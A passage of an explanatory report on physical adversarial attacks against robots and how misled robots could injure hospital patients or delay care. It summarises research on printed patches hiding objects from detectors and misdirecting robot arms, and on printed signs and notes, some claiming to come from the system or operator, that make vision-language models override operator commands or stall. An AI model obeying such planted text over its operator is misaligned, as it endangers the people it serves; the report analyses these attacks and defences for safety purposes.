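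All the printed results depend on full access to the detector. Na and colleagues tested attacks without that access only digitally. Patches computed on Faster R-CNN hid about 50% of the snacks and 56% of the fruit from YOLOv5, but random noise alone hid 34% and 39%. The rates rose to 72% and 65% when the team first trained a copy of the detector on its outputs for many pictures. A shopper might be able to collect such outputs from a checkout screen, but a passer-by would find this much harder with a delivery robot that doesn't display what it has detected.

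### Patches that stop a robot from finding things

A robot searching a building for an object can fail at its task without hitting anything. In *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attacks in Embodied Vision Navigation*, Chen, Tu and colleagues (2024) worked entirely in a simulator, where a robot had to find a named object, such as a television, in a place it hadn't seen before. The robot used Mask R-CNN, a network that outlines each object, to recognise its target. With full access to this network, the team computed a partly transparent patch and attached it to the target.

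Across six kinds of object, the average task success rate fell from 94.85% to 72.46%, and the robot took less direct routes. Success fell from 100% to 60% for the television but stayed at 94% for the bed. The figures for single objects may rest on few runs. Chen and colleagues describe 100 runs for each kind of object, but a success rate such as the sofa's 78.57% cannot come from exactly 100 runs. It could come from 11 successes in 14.

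Their results also suggest that a robot benefits from looking more than once, because one good view may be enough for a search to succeed. The network missed the television in 98% of 100 test views with the patch, compared with 19% without it, yet the robot still found the television in 60% of its runs. Software differences may also explain part of the gap, because the navigation simulator could not draw transparent materials and showed the patch differently from the program the team used to compute it.

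In a hospital, this result would apply most directly to a robot that searches for a wheelchair or an infusion pump, and the harm would be lost time. A robot that takes medicines to a known place on a stored map has no such search to disrupt.

Chen and colleagues attacked only object recognition. Some robots also use a network to estimate distances from an ordinary picture, or compare the camera's view with a stored map to work out where they are. A drop in object recognition is not evidence that a printed patch would disrupt either of these functions. Depth cameras are less vulnerable to a flat printed patch, and the attacks on depth-based systems that Chen and colleagues cite used small solid objects. Evidence on navigation is scarce partly because few people have studied it. The survey *Safety of Embodied Navigation* (2025) describes research on attacks against navigating robots as "relatively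 limited".

### Signs that change a robot's decision

If a robot chooses its actions with a vision-language model, an attacker can try a printed instruction instead of a patch. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) built such signs for drones and road vehicles. Their attacker could send pictures to the model and knew the developer's task instructions, but had no access to the model's internals. A program selected the wording from a short list and adjusted the sign's appearance until the model gave the wrong command for many different pictures.

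Most of the tests were digital. The attacks' highest success rates were 95.5% for a drone that had to identify a particular vehicle, 81.8% for driving decisions and 72.8% for a drone choosing a roof to land on. In simulated flights, the drone always chose the clear roof when there was no sign. When the team put a sign on the cluttered roof labeling it safe, the drone went there in 92% of runs.

Burbano and colleagues also printed signs for a real robotic vehicle. They parked a second vehicle directly in front of it, so the correct command was to stop, but the signs told it to go ahead. The table shows the share of pictures for which each model gave the wrong command.

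| Model | No sign | Sign on the obstacle | Sign beside the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4% | 88% | 93% |
| InternVL | 17% | 54% | 42% |

The vehicle's own camera photographed the printed sign in varied light and in different positions, so the test used a physical sign. However, the scores are based on commands issued for photographs, and the team doesn't report the number of collisions. The tests without an attack had no sign, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the words from the effect of a new object in view. The models' explanations do suggest that the words mattered. In one, GPT-4o wrote that moving forward could cause a collision, but recommended it because the sign suggested that it was safe.

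An attacker could do some of this without a computer. In digital driving tests on GPT-4o, signs with well-chosen words in plain black and white succeeded 66% of the time, compared with 84% for signs whose appearance the program had also optimised. The choice of words mattered more than the appearance. With poorly chosen words, the attack on the vehicle-identifying drone never worked on GPT-4o, whatever the colours. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked in examples, so hospital staff might walk past a sign that affects the robot but is in a language they cannot read.

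In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) tested 20 short printed notes without optimising them. At the Singapore University of Technology and Design, they laid each note on a table where a robot arm was supposed to sort plastic fruit and vegetables into coloured baskets. They photographed the table from above and asked three vision-language models what the arm should do, but the arm never moved.

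The team combined the notes with three table layouts and three versions of the operator's command, and included a neutral greeting as a control. They ran each combination ten times on each model, for a total of 5,670 queries. Their settings make a model answer nearly the same way each time, so the number of independent results is closer to 567.

Gemini 2.5 Flash followed the notes most often (29.4% of trials), just ahead of GPT-4o (27.0%), while Qwen3-VL-32B did so only 5.0% of the time. The neutral greeting never caused an error. The wording of the notes made a large difference:

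- Notes that looked like ordinary labels for a basket never worked.
- Notes that claimed to come from the system, the operator or a safety rule worked in 57% to 80% of trials on GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on the command.
- Notes that contradicted the command worked in 20% to 47% of trials on the same two models.
- Notes that rewrote the sorting rule worked only when the operator's command had stated a rule. Gemini then followed them in 38% of trials.

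A more detailed command gave no protection. On Gemini, the attack's overall success rate rose from 21% with the simplest command to 41% with the one that spelled out the sorting rule.

In 99.9% of the successful attacks, the model's explanation mentioned the note. The models had read the text and given it priority over the operator's command, whereas an object detector fooled by a pattern fails to detect the person behind it. Samarakoon and colleagues attribute the low success rate of attacks on Qwen to the model overlooking the notes, and suspect that more conspicuous notes would work better. Their figures only partly support this, since Qwen mentioned the note and rejected it in 20% of the failed attacks.

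They also tried three remedies. Telling the model to ignore any text in the scene reduced successful attacks by 75% on GPT-4o and 99% on Gemini. Asking the same model to check the plan in a separate query reduced them by 85% and 90%. Covering all text in the picture before the model received it stopped every attack, but this would be awkward in a hospital, where a robot may have to read room numbers or, in an example from Samarakoon and colleagues, medication labels. They did not test notes written to get around these remedies.

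Studies that feed a sign's words directly into the robot's software are weaker evidence about printed signs. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) represents a notice on a wall or counter by adding its text to the robot's list of observations. The paper describes the resulting success rates as an upper bound, because a real robot would sometimes misread the notice.

### Signs that slow a robot down

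A sign can also delay a decision without changing it. In *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems*, Han, Wu and Chen (2026) searched for text that makes a vision-language model write out long reasoning before it answers. The model produces text piece by piece, so longer reasoning delays the answer. Random text had almost no effect. The effective signs combined several demands that were hard to satisfy together, and the model kept going back over its reasoning.

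The team at Michigan Technological University developed the texts on one model, Gemma3, and overlaid them on 3,000 road photographs. Gemma3 took 2.25 to 6.96 times as long to answer with a text in the photograph as without one, depending on the text. Kimi-VL and Qwen3-VL, which the team had not used to develop the texts, took 1.15 to 3.11 times as long.

For the printed test, Han and colleagues put an A3 sign in an office about 1.9 m from a camera mounted on a robotic vehicle. Kimi-VL took 4.74 times as long to answer, Qwen3-VL 2.06 times and Gemma3 2.03 times, based on three measurements each. In their ethics section, they say they did not test attacks on real robots, which seems to conflict with this description. Help Net Security's *An AI overthinking attack can tie a robot up* reports that the vehicle never moved. It was in effect a camera stand, which likely explains the apparent conflict.

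The absolute times matter more for safety than the ratios. In one digital example, a model took 8.2 seconds to answer with random text in the picture and 47.7 seconds with optimised text. A robot whose model needs eight seconds for an ordinary decision cannot depend on it to stop for someone who steps out of a doorway, even without an attack, so its designers would have to give that task to a faster system. A sign with optimised text would then more plausibly leave the robot waiting in a corridor than cause a collision, though the robot might block a bed or delay a delivery that a ward needs. Han and colleagues recommend limiting the length of the model's output and the time it may take, with a simpler decision rule as a fallback.

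### What could carry over to a hospital corridor

The results on hiding objects are the most relevant to robots that use a camera-based detector. The mock shop tests used indoor lighting, an ordinary webcam and paper patches, all of which an attacker could find in a hospital or bring there. The attacker would still need the robot's detector or a close copy. The evidence is weaker for the example of the nurse and the sheet on the wall, because the patches in the shop tests were attached to the objects they hid. The two tests of printed patches placed elsewhere in the picture were Lee and Kolter's webcam demonstration and the indoor scene that Schack and colleagues filmed, and neither involved a moving robot.

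The results on printed instructions apply only if a model that reads words affects what the robot does. The manufacturers' descriptions of current hospital robots covered earlier don't mention one. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may respond differently to the same signs. But if hospitals adopt robots that use such a model, an attacker will need much less skill than a patch attack requires. A patch usually loses much of its strength on an unfamiliar detector, whereas two of the notes that Samarakoon and colleagues tested worked on all three models, in 80% and 67% of trials on average.

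Burbano and colleagues argue against making such robots ignore text. A self-driving car sometimes has to obey a road worker holding up a sign, and a hospital robot might have to obey a notice that a corridor is closed. The robot would then need a way to judge whether an instruction suits its task and surroundings, a problem Burbano and colleagues leave open.

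## What do patches do to robot arms and learned surgical systems?

In laboratory tests, printed patches have made robot arms grip in the wrong place and fail at tasks they usually complete. Because the arms actually moved, these tests come closer to measuring harm than most of those in the previous section, which measured only a model's output. None of the arms was performing surgery, so the tests are only indirect evidence about learned surgical systems.

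### An arm that closed on a hand

In *Physical Adversarial Attack on a Robotic Arm*, Jia, Poskitt and colleagues (2022) attacked a UR10e, an industrial arm designed to work beside people. The arm was meant to take a card that a visitor held out. A camera on the gripper filmed the card, the detector YOLOv3 drew a box around it, and a second program followed the centre of the box. Once the centre had stayed still for two seconds, the arm stopped and the gripper closed.

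The team printed a patch and put it on the card. They wanted the detector to miss the card and label the hand holding it as a card instead, so they had the computer minimise the sum of two losses. The first was the total of the detector's scores for the regions it identified as the card. The second was the reciprocal of its scores for the region it identified as another object, here the hand. The sum falls as the card's scores drop and the hand's scores rise.

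The attack was white-box, and the attacker also knew how the second program used the detector's output. That program ignored low-confidence detections and acted only on a position that held steady, so a patch that fooled the detector for a few frames would have achieved nothing. The team therefore designed their patch to keep the false position fixed. They computed it on 50 photographs of people holding different cards, and estimate that an attacker could get enough pictures from a ten-second video.

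In 20 trials with this patch, the gripper hit the visitor's hand five times (25%). In the other 15 it closed somewhere else, and it never gripped the card properly. The team also tried a patch meant only to spoil the detector's estimate of the card's position, and reported a 90% success rate over another 20 trials. The paper defines success as hitting the hand, but the arm was fooled in some way in exactly 90% of these trials, so the reported rate probably includes missed grips. The paper's combined success rate of 57.5% is therefore hard to interpret.

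With so few trials, the true rate of hits on the hand could plausibly be from 11% to 47%. Jia and colleagues also give no failure rate for a card that is plain or has a random pattern. A patch covers part of the card, and that alone could make the arm miss, but it would not explain why the gripper went for the hand.

The digital tests are less informative because the team counted an attack as successful if the detected centre moved at all. Every attack succeeded by that measure, but the smallest shift was half a pixel in a picture 2,000 pixels wide. When success required the detector to mistake the hand for the card, the digital success rate was 23%, close to the physical result.

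Jia and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, this was the first attack on object locations to cause an incident involving a person on a real system. They also call it the first adversarial patch to succeed against a real-world industrial system. The arm was an industrial product, but it was picking cards in a demonstration, not working on a production line.

People could take part safely because the UR10e has 14 built-in safety functions, including limits on speed and force. These reduced the risk of severe injury but did not stop the gripper from closing on a hand. A hospital robot that took sample tubes from nurses would also have to tell the tube from the fingers, and its gripping force would largely determine how badly a mistake hurt the nurse.

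### How one wrong movement leads to another

A robot with a learned policy repeats a cycle. At step t, the policy f receives a picture x_t and an instruction l, and outputs a movement:

a_t = f(x_t, l)

The movement a_t changes the state of the robot and its surroundings from s_t to s_{t+1}, and the camera then takes the next picture, x_{t+1}. A patch that changes a_t therefore also changes what the policy sees next. For example, if a patch makes an arm stop 3 cm to the left of a bottle, the next picture shows the gripper where it would not normally be, and the policy must choose a movement for a situation that may have been rare in its training. If it chooses badly, the following picture is even more unusual.

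Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PASA-KV*, separated the direct effect of a patch from the effect of the arm already being off course. In a simulator, they ran a learned policy called FastWAM on ten tasks with no patch, a patch in the first picture only, or a patch in every picture, always from the same starting positions. After a single patched picture, the policy went back to choosing almost the same movements it would have chosen from the same arm position if it had never seen the patch. But the arm was already in a different position, and its path stayed different from the one in the unpatched run. A patch in every picture pushed the arm further from that unpatched path.

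A robot might therefore go wrong after it has passed a patch or turned its camera away. The test used only one starting position per task and compared movements without counting failed tasks.

The same cycle also lets a robot correct itself, because each new picture can show that the gripper is in the wrong place. The card-picking arm could no longer do this once its program had decided to close the gripper, because its detector stopped working at that point.

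### Attacks on vision-language-action models

The card-picking arm used a detector to find its target and ordinary software to plan the movement. In a vision-language-action (VLA) model, one network does both, so a patch can change the movement directly. In *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2024), Wang, Han and colleagues attacked OpenVLA, a model that anyone can download. At each step, the model outputs seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its rotation and one for opening or closing it.

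OpenVLA picks the numbers for position and rotation from 256 levels each. If a patch only moves a choice to the next level, the model's answer is technically wrong but the arm hardly notices the difference. The team's strongest attack therefore pushes each number towards the end of its range that is further from the correct value. The computer minimises the average of

L = Σ (y_soft − y_adv)²

where y_adv is the far end of the range, y_soft is the average of all the levels weighted by the probabilities the model gives them, and the sum runs over the numbers under attack. The attacker had full access to the model.

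The tests used LIBERO, a simulator with four groups of ten tabletop tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate. OpenVLA failed in 23.5% of runs without a patch and in 100% with the best simulated patch. A patch of random noise raised the failure rate only to 28.3%, so almost all of the damage came from optimising the patch. A standard attack that made the model's answers wrong caused failure in 99.5% of runs, so the special loss was not essential.

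On recorded pictures, the best patch shifted the three position outputs by an average of 18% of the largest possible error. Errors of this kind, though not extreme, were enough to make every task fail in the simulator, where each error affected the next picture.

In 100 trials with a real UR10e, the attack succeeded more than 43% of the time. Wang and colleagues do not say whether they printed this patch or overlaid it on the webcam's pictures. They also do not report how often the real arm failed without a patch, so some of the 43% may be ordinary failures. The failure rates of up to 100% under the paper's heading "Physical" also come from simulator tests. "Physical" there refers to patches that the team computed from recordings of real robots.

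Task success rates do not measure how dangerous a failure is, because an arm that freezes above the table and an arm that swings into someone both count as failures. Wang and colleagues saw erratic movements in the real trials and consider them a significant risk to people, but they did not measure forces or count collisions.

They also tried to steer the arm by computing patches meant to hold chosen outputs at zero. In the simulator, holding all three position outputs at zero made every task fail, but this is weak evidence of control because almost any large disturbance would do the same. The arm's paths are better evidence, since they show less movement along the axis under attack. Even so, limiting movement in one direction doesn't show that an attacker could guide the arm to a chosen place.

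### Patches against an unfamiliar model

Some of the patches the team computed for OpenVLA resembled the joints of a robot arm. The team suspects that the model had learned to rely on how the few robots in its training images looked. A patch that exploits this reliance might not work on a model without it, and an attacker outside a hospital is unlikely to have a copy of the robot's model.

Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, tried to make one patch that works on many models. Their method attacks the features, the numbers that a model's vision part passes to the part that chooses movements. They found that a linear formula could predict about 65% of the variation in one model's features from those of a related model. A patch that strongly disturbs the features of the model the attacker has should therefore also disturb those of the target. Two further terms in the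 loss draw the model's attention to the patch and make the patch's features resemble those of common command words, such as "pick up" or "left".

The table shows average task success in the LIBERO simulator, with simulated patches. Lu et al. and Wang et al. tested all four groups of tasks, while Wu et al. tested only the group with the longest tasks.

| Model under attack | Model used to compute the patch | Success without patch | Success with patch | Source |
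|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | OpenVLA | 76.5% | 0% | Wang and colleagues (2024) |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one version for all tasks | OpenVLA | 98.25% | 5.75% | Lu and colleagues |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one version per group of tasks | OpenVLA | 97% | 43.5% | Lu and colleagues |
| π0 | OpenVLA | 92% | 86% | Lu and colleagues |
| FastWAM | FastWAM | 92.4% | 0% | Wu and colleagues |
| LingBot-VA | LingBot-VA | 92.4% | 87.2% | Wu and colleagues |
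| Cosmos Policy | Cosmos Policy | 96.8% | 89.2% | Wu and colleagues |

The fall to 5.75% was on OpenVLA-OFT, a retrained version of OpenVLA, so the patch was transferring between closely related models. On π0, which has a different design and different training data, success fell by only six percentage points. Even this small loss may not come from the optimisation, because random noise lowered OpenVLA's success by about five points in the earlier tests, and Lu and colleagues report no random-noise test on π0.

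Retraining a public model on private data may therefore give a manufacturer little protection against this attack. For now, a model unrelated to the public one is harder to attack.

Patch size mattered here, as it did for detectors. In simulator tests on the separate OpenVLA-OFT versions, Lu and colleagues used patches computed from recordings of real robots. The robot's task success rate was about 80% when the patch covered 3% of the picture, 62% at 5% and 21% at 10%.

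Lu and colleagues also tried their patches on a real arm in a few trials of three tasks, and the arm failed in every trial. They describe placing the patches in different positions, which suggests that they printed them, but they do not say so. They also do not name the model that controlled the arm or give its success rate without a patch. The videos show that the failure can happen on a real robot, but not how often. They expect physical attacks to be harder, because a real robot smooths its movements and can tolerate some bad decisions.

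### A printed patch made from a short observation

The clearest test of a printed patch on a VLA model is *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026), by Wang, Han and colleagues (a different team from the 2024 one, despite the shared surnames). Earlier attacks assumed that the attacker could study recordings of the whole task. Here the attacker sees only the first 10 to 40 steps of a task that may last several hundred, then must choose one patch and leave it in place.

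The attacker still needs information from inside the model. The method first places the patch where the model's attention weights are highest. These weights show which parts of the picture the model links to the words of the instruction. The method then optimises the patch's pattern to draw the model's attention away from the objects named in the instruction and to turn the gripper sharply off its smooth path.

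In the simulator, OpenVLA failed in 73% to 91% of runs with patches based on the first 30 steps, depending on the group of tasks. With patches based on only ten steps, it failed in 33% to 83% of runs. These figures include runs that would have failed without a patch. The attack was weakest on short tasks with little room to move, where the arm could correct small errors before the end. Computing a patch took under a minute on one high-end graphics processor, so access to the model is a bigger obstacle for an attacker than computing time.

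For the physical test, the team printed a patch 18 cm square and fixed it to a rigid support in the workspace, roughly facing a camera above the table. OpenVLA controlled a ROKAE arm, and the team ran each task 50 times with the patch and 50 times without it.

| Task | Success without patch | Success with printed patch |
|---|---|---|
| Put a bottle of ranch dressing into a pot | 72% | 12% |
| Move a toy tiger from a red bowl to a grey one | 58% | 8% |

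The differences are far too large to be due to chance. They were also measured with a real camera filming a sheet of paper, which the other VLA studies either did not do or did not document. However, the camera did not move and the patch faced it squarely, so the test avoided most of the problems with angle and distance that a robot in a corridor would create. A robot arm at a fixed pharmacy bench would be closer to the test conditions.

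The physical test also had no control with a random pattern, so it cannot show how much of the loss came from the optimised design and how much from placing a large, colourful, unfamiliar object in the scene. The 2024 team's simulator results suggest that random noise has little effect on OpenVLA, but this may not hold with a real camera and a different scene.

### World action models, and what a random patch can do

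FastWAM belongs to a newer family of policies called world action models, which combine the choice of a movement with a learned model of how the scene changes. Wu and colleagues asked which parts of such a network a patch has to disturb to make the robot fail. FastWAM handles the picture as many small pieces, and the part that chooses the movement reads them through this calculation:

y_i = Σ_j A_ij V_j, with A_ij = softmax_j( Q_i · K_j / √d )

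- Q_i, the query, represents what the movement part is looking for.
- K_j, the key, determines how well piece j of the picture matches the query.
- V_j, the value, is the information that piece j supplies.
- A_ij is the share of attention that piece j receives. The softmax function makes these shares add up to 1, and d is the length of the query and key.
- y_i is the information that the movement part receives.

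The formula shows why a large disturbance inside the network may be harmless. If a patch changes V_j greatly but A_ij is close to zero, the change hardly affects the movement part. Across FastWAM's 30 layers, the size of the disturbance only modestly predicted how often the robot then failed.

The team therefore ran a short trial attack on each layer to find where the patch most changed what the movement part read. A patch aimed at the top three layers by this measure cut the task success rate to 1.5% in 200 runs. The rate was 47.5% when the three layers were chosen only for the size of the disturbance. In the larger test, the best patch targeted five layers and reduced the success rate to zero.

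The method worked much less well on two other world action models, LingBot-VA and Cosmos Policy. They kept success rates of 87.2% and 89.2%, even though the attacker had full access to each model and computed a separate patch for it. Under several other attacks, LingBot-VA's success rate was up to 2.6 percentage points higher than with no patch, so small differences in these tests may be due to chance. The team tested only one trained copy of each model. The results are a reason to test every product separately, but they do not prove that either model's design is safe against other attacks.

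Wu and colleagues also tested a separately trained FastWAM on a real Piper arm with one camera on its head and another on its wrist. They overlaid the patch on the head camera's image only. With the patch, the arm failed all ten trials of each of three tasks that it could do without one, including stacking bowls. The patch always covered the same pixels, and they had not trained it to withstand changes in position, angle or light, so a printed copy would probably work less well.

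None of these FastWAM tests included a random pattern, so they do not show how much of the damage depended on optimising the patch. The 2024 tests of OpenVLA by Wang and colleagues suggest that the effect of a random pattern depends on the task. Random noise raised the failure rate from 15.3% to 28.8% in the Spatial group of tasks, with wide variation between tasks, but only from 20.8% to 21.0% in the Goal group.

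A policy that is sensitive to unfamiliar patterns could fail without any attacker, because hospitals are full of new stickers, posters and brightly coloured packaging. A hospital can test how a robot reacts to these without knowing how to compute a patch. Wu and colleagues also tried defences, as did the 2024 team, and these are described in a later section.

### Learned policies for surgery

The arms in these tests handled cards, bottles and bowls, not surgical instruments. Jin and colleagues studied a video-stream attack on learned telesurgery policies. That attack needs access to the system, so their study cannot show whether a printed patch would work in surgery.

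If a surgical policy responded to a patch as these arms did, an attacker would find it easier to stop the policy from completing its task than to steer the instrument in a chosen direction or to a chosen place. The card-picking arm missed its grip in all 20 trials of the steering patch but hit the hand in only five.

An attacker with little control over the instrument's direction would find it harder to injure a chosen structure, such as a nearby artery. But an instrument that strays in an unplanned direction can still cut or tear tissue, and a failed suture may have to be redone while the patient remains under anaesthetic.

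A printed patch would first have to be in front of the right camera. During keyhole surgery that camera is inside the patient, so the attacker would have to put the pattern on something that enters the body, such as an instrument or a piece of gauze. The pattern would be small, possibly wet or stained with blood, and in full view of the surgeon.

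## How could a misled robot injure a patient or delay care?

A wrong output from a vision model can harm a patient only if the robot's software acts on it and the resulting movement or standstill affects the patient before a sensor, a member of staff or the patient can correct it. Searches found no experiment that followed this whole sequence from patch to injury. Patch experiments cover the first steps, while crash tests and records of ordinary robot failures give some idea of the last ones.

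### From the camera to the patient

Suppose an 85-year-old patient with a walking frame comes out of a bathroom as a delivery robot approaches, and a printed patch beside the door hides her from the robot's object detector. The patch has to keep working as the robot gets closer, and software that uses earlier images to keep track of her could still defeat it.

If the patch keeps working, the planning software receives a list of objects that leaves out the patient. Some robots have other information to plan with. Relay Robotics, which makes a hospital delivery robot, describes a map that combines data from cameras, lidar and other sensors. If a laser measures something solid in the doorway, the planner can steer around it even if the detector hasn't labelled it a person.

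Once a misled robot is heading for a patient, a low speed limit or a protective stop can still prevent or soften the collision. The patient may also step back, or a nurse may press the emergency button. If the robot hits the patient, the severity of the injury depends largely on whether the patient falls and how soon someone helps.

A patch can also delay care by making the robot detect an obstacle that isn't there. The robot stops, and the patient misses a dose unless someone notices and fetches the medicine. Stopping is usually the safest thing a robot can do when a person may be in the way, so the best way to prevent a missed dose is to have an alarm sound after the robot stops and a member of staff available to take over the delivery.

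The consequences of missing a person also depend on what the software uses the detector for. *An in-situ participatory approach for assistive robots* (Gebellí and Ros, 2025) describes a robot that patrolled a ward for older orthopaedic patients in Badalona, Spain. It located itself with a laser scanner and avoided obstacles with the scanner and a depth camera. A separate program looked for people in ordinary and thermal images, but only to raise alarms about falls and patients out of bed. On this robot, a patch that hid a person from that program could cause a missed fall but probably not a collision.

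### Failure modes and the evidence for them

The table lists six failures. None of its experiments involved patients, and the last column gives the assumptions needed to apply them to a hospital.

| Failure | Type of robot | Possible consequence | Strongest evidence | What is only inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person missed | Delivery robot that detects people by camera | Collision, fall, fracture | Printed patches hid 69% of snacks and 78% of model fruit from a fixed camera (Na and colleagues) | That a patch would hide a patient for long enough and no other sensor would stop the robot |
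| False obstacle | Delivery robot | Late medicine, blocked corridor | Printed patches made a detector report absent goods in 24% and 45% of tests (Na and colleagues) | That the robot would stop and staff would not step in |
| Wrong identity or item | Mobile robot with an arm, or a robot that identifies patients | Wrong medicine or specimen | Printed patches produced a wrong label of the attacker's choice in 10% of tests (Na and colleagues) | That the same would work on medicines or patients |
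| Wrong location | Robot that finds its position by camera | Delivery to the wrong ward | No direct test found. A simulated patch cut success in finding objects from 95% to 72% (Chen and colleagues) | The whole path, since finding an object is a different function |
| Wrong movement | Robot arm that hands over or takes items | Crushed fingers, spilled specimen | With a printed patch, a gripper closed on a person's hand in 5 of 20 trials (Jia and colleagues) | That a hospital arm would do the same and cause injury |
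| Freeze or slow decision | Robot that plans with a vision-language model | Late delivery or late help | A printed sign made three models take 2.0 to 4.7 times as long to answer, on a vehicle that never moved (Han and colleagues) | That the delay would matter to a patient |

### How far a robot travels before it stops

A robot that detects a patient late keeps moving while its software processes the image and the brakes begin to act. If this takes 0.5 s and the robot then slows by 1 m/s every second, it travels 0.5v metres before braking and v²/2 metres while braking, where v is its initial speed in m/s.

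| Speed | Before braking | While braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 m/s | 0.40 m | 0.32 m | 0.72 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.50 m | 0.50 m | 1.00 m |
| 2.0 m/s | 1.00 m | 2.00 m | 3.00 m |

These speeds are realistic. Panasonic's *Autonomous Mobility Robot for More Secure and Comfortable Life* (2019) gives top speeds of 1 m/s for its HOSPI hospital delivery robot and 0.8 m/s for HOSPI Cargo, a larger model then under development. *Impact of smart and digital transformation on pharmacy intravenous admixture services* describes a robot in a Chinese hospital that delivers infusions at 2.0 m/s.

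In the earlier camera example, an A4 patch covered too few pixels to be much use beyond about 2 m. If such a patch hides the patient once the robot is within 2 m, a robot travelling at 0.8 m/s has 1.6 s to detect her again and still stop in time. At ten pictures a second, the patch would have to work in about 16 consecutive pictures to cause a collision. If the detector finds her only when she is 0.5 m away, the robot has 0.1 m left when it starts braking and hits her at √(0.8² − 2 × 1 × 0.1), or about 0.66 m/s. A robot travelling at 2 m/s has to detect people at least 3 m away to stop in time, and an attacker would need a larger patch at that distance.

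A heavily loaded robot may brake more slowly than this example assumes. KBS Gastrotechnik's *Datasheet* (2023) lists braking distances of 40 cm empty and 90 cm fully loaded for a restaurant robot with a top speed of 0.8 m/s. If the longer distance applies at top speed and excludes the half-second delay, the loaded robot would need 1.3 m to stop.

The robot's kinetic energy is ½mv². Panasonic gives a mass of about 220 kg for HOSPI Cargo, so at 0.8 m/s its energy is ½ × 220 × 0.8² = 70.4 J, about the same as a 7 kg weight dropped from 1 m. The standard HOSPI weighs less, about 170 kg, but has 85 J at its top speed of 1 m/s. A load can add much more energy. The TUG T3 can carry 340 kg at up to 0.76 m/s, according to a specification sheet from Aethon, and that load alone would have about 98 J. These robots only illustrate the physics. There is no evidence that a patch could mislead them, and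 Panasonic's earlier case study lists a camera on the HOSPI only as an option.

Little of this energy goes into the first impact if the person is free to move. In a simple model of two colliding bodies, the most energy that can go into deforming them is ½μv², where v is their relative speed, μ = m₁m₂ / (m₁ + m₂), and m₁ and m₂ are their masses. For a 220 kg robot hitting a child's 2.7 kg head at 0.8 m/s, ignoring the rest of the body, this is less than 1 J, and a 20 kg robot would lower it by only about 11%. Simulations in *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children* (Paez-Granados and Billard, 2022) likewise showed that a robot's mass made little difference to head injuries once it exceeded 20 kg.

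The robot's full mass matters much more if the patient is standing against a wall or a bed. The patient cannot move with the robot, so the robot loses nearly all of its 70 J of kinetic energy against the patient's body and whatever is behind it, and its motors may keep pushing.

### Why frail patients are at greater risk

Paez-Granados and Billard drove a wheeled mobility device into crash-test dummies. In the adult tests, the device and its dummy passenger together weighed 133 kg and hit the lower leg. From the measured forces, they estimated a 7.7% chance of a broken shin bone at 1.0 m/s, 14.9% at 1.5 m/s and 33.2% at 3.1 m/s. They report that the risk of fracture is 1.68 times higher for men over 70 and 1.89 times higher for women of that age. If these factors apply directly, the estimate at 1.0 m/s rises to about 13% for the men and 15% for the women. They did not test 0.8 m/s, at which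 the risk should be somewhat lower.

The fall after a collision can do more damage than the collision. One of the adult dummy's three falls would probably have caused a serious head injury, as would seven of the child dummy's 14. Slow impacts were no safer in this respect. A dummy cannot step to regain its balance or put out a hand, so these results overstate the risk to a healthy adult. They may be more accurate for a patient who is sedated or has just had hip surgery.

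A misled robot could make an older patient fall by bumping into them, or by nudging their walking frame and taking away their support without touching them. In *Interactions during falls with environmental objects*, Shishov, Komisar and colleagues (2024) analysed videos of 1,759 falls in two Canadian care homes, where the residents who fell were on average about 84 years old. A push or pull from another person started 13% of the falls, and bumping into a person or object started 2%. In another 7% (122 falls), the resident lost the support of an object, which was a walking frame in 49 cases. The study recorded no falls caused by robots, so the risk from robots is an inference from these other causes.

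Even a near miss could be dangerous. *The Effect of Fall Biomechanics on Risk for Hip Fracture* includes the case of an 84-year-old woman who broke her hip after losing her balance while standing and turning. A robot that appears without warning might make a patient turn in the same way. In Macau, an older woman went to hospital after a humanoid robot startled her on a pavement, though she had no physical injury, according to The Indian Express' *‘Tech needs manners’* (2026).

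Hospital equipment adds risks that the crash tests did not cover. A drip stand is narrow and connected by tubing to a patient's vein. A robot that caught the tubing or pushed the stand away could pull out the needle or interrupt a drug. Patients in bed usually cannot move out of the way, and their arms or tubes may hang over the side. Robots that move beds could increase these risks, because an attached bed would make the robot longer and heavier and might block its view. PYMNTS's *Robots Give Hospitals More Capacity Without Adding Beds* reports that NEURA Robotics launched a robot for moving empty beds in September 2026.

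Manufacturers can reduce injuries from collisions by covering the robot in rubber. In simulations by Paez-Granados and Billard, this lowered the peak acceleration of the head by up to 82%.

### Collisions and stoppages without an attacker

Robots already hit people and get stuck for ordinary reasons. The cases below show what can happen when a robot makes a mistake, but they are not evidence of attacks.

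The most detailed account of an injury involves a Starship delivery robot at Arizona State University. According to court documents reported by FOX 10 Phoenix, the robot crossed in front of a 73-year-old parking attendant in September 2023, then reversed into her lower leg as she walked behind it. KJZZ's *Lawsuit claims ASU employee was struck, injured by a food delivery robot* (2026) adds, citing a police report, that she fell on her back and the robot reversed into her again while she was on the ground. She had a 10 cm cut near her elbow, back pain and trouble walking. Her lawsuit blames defective sensors and software, which is still an allegation.

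Some hospital robots might also reverse into people. In the planning software that Sorokoletova and Iocchi tested in simulation, a robot that cannot get past a person in a very narrow corridor backs up slowly until it finds free space. If a patch made the robot detect a person who was not there, it might back up towards real people behind it, though nobody has tested this.

A collision can delay care without injuring anyone. CBS News' *Ambulance collides with food delivery robot in Hollywood, no injuries reported* (2026) reports that an ambulance carrying a patient collided with a delivery robot. A second ambulance had to complete the journey.

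Records from inside hospitals mostly concern stoppages. The patrol robot in Badalona operated for 328 hours over two months. It raised 225 alarms, about one every hour and a half, because it could not continue without help, and staff had to come and clear the way. They also restarted the whole system 36 times and pressed the emergency button 45 times. Most of those presses weren't for emergencies but to release the motors so staff could push the robot back to its charger.

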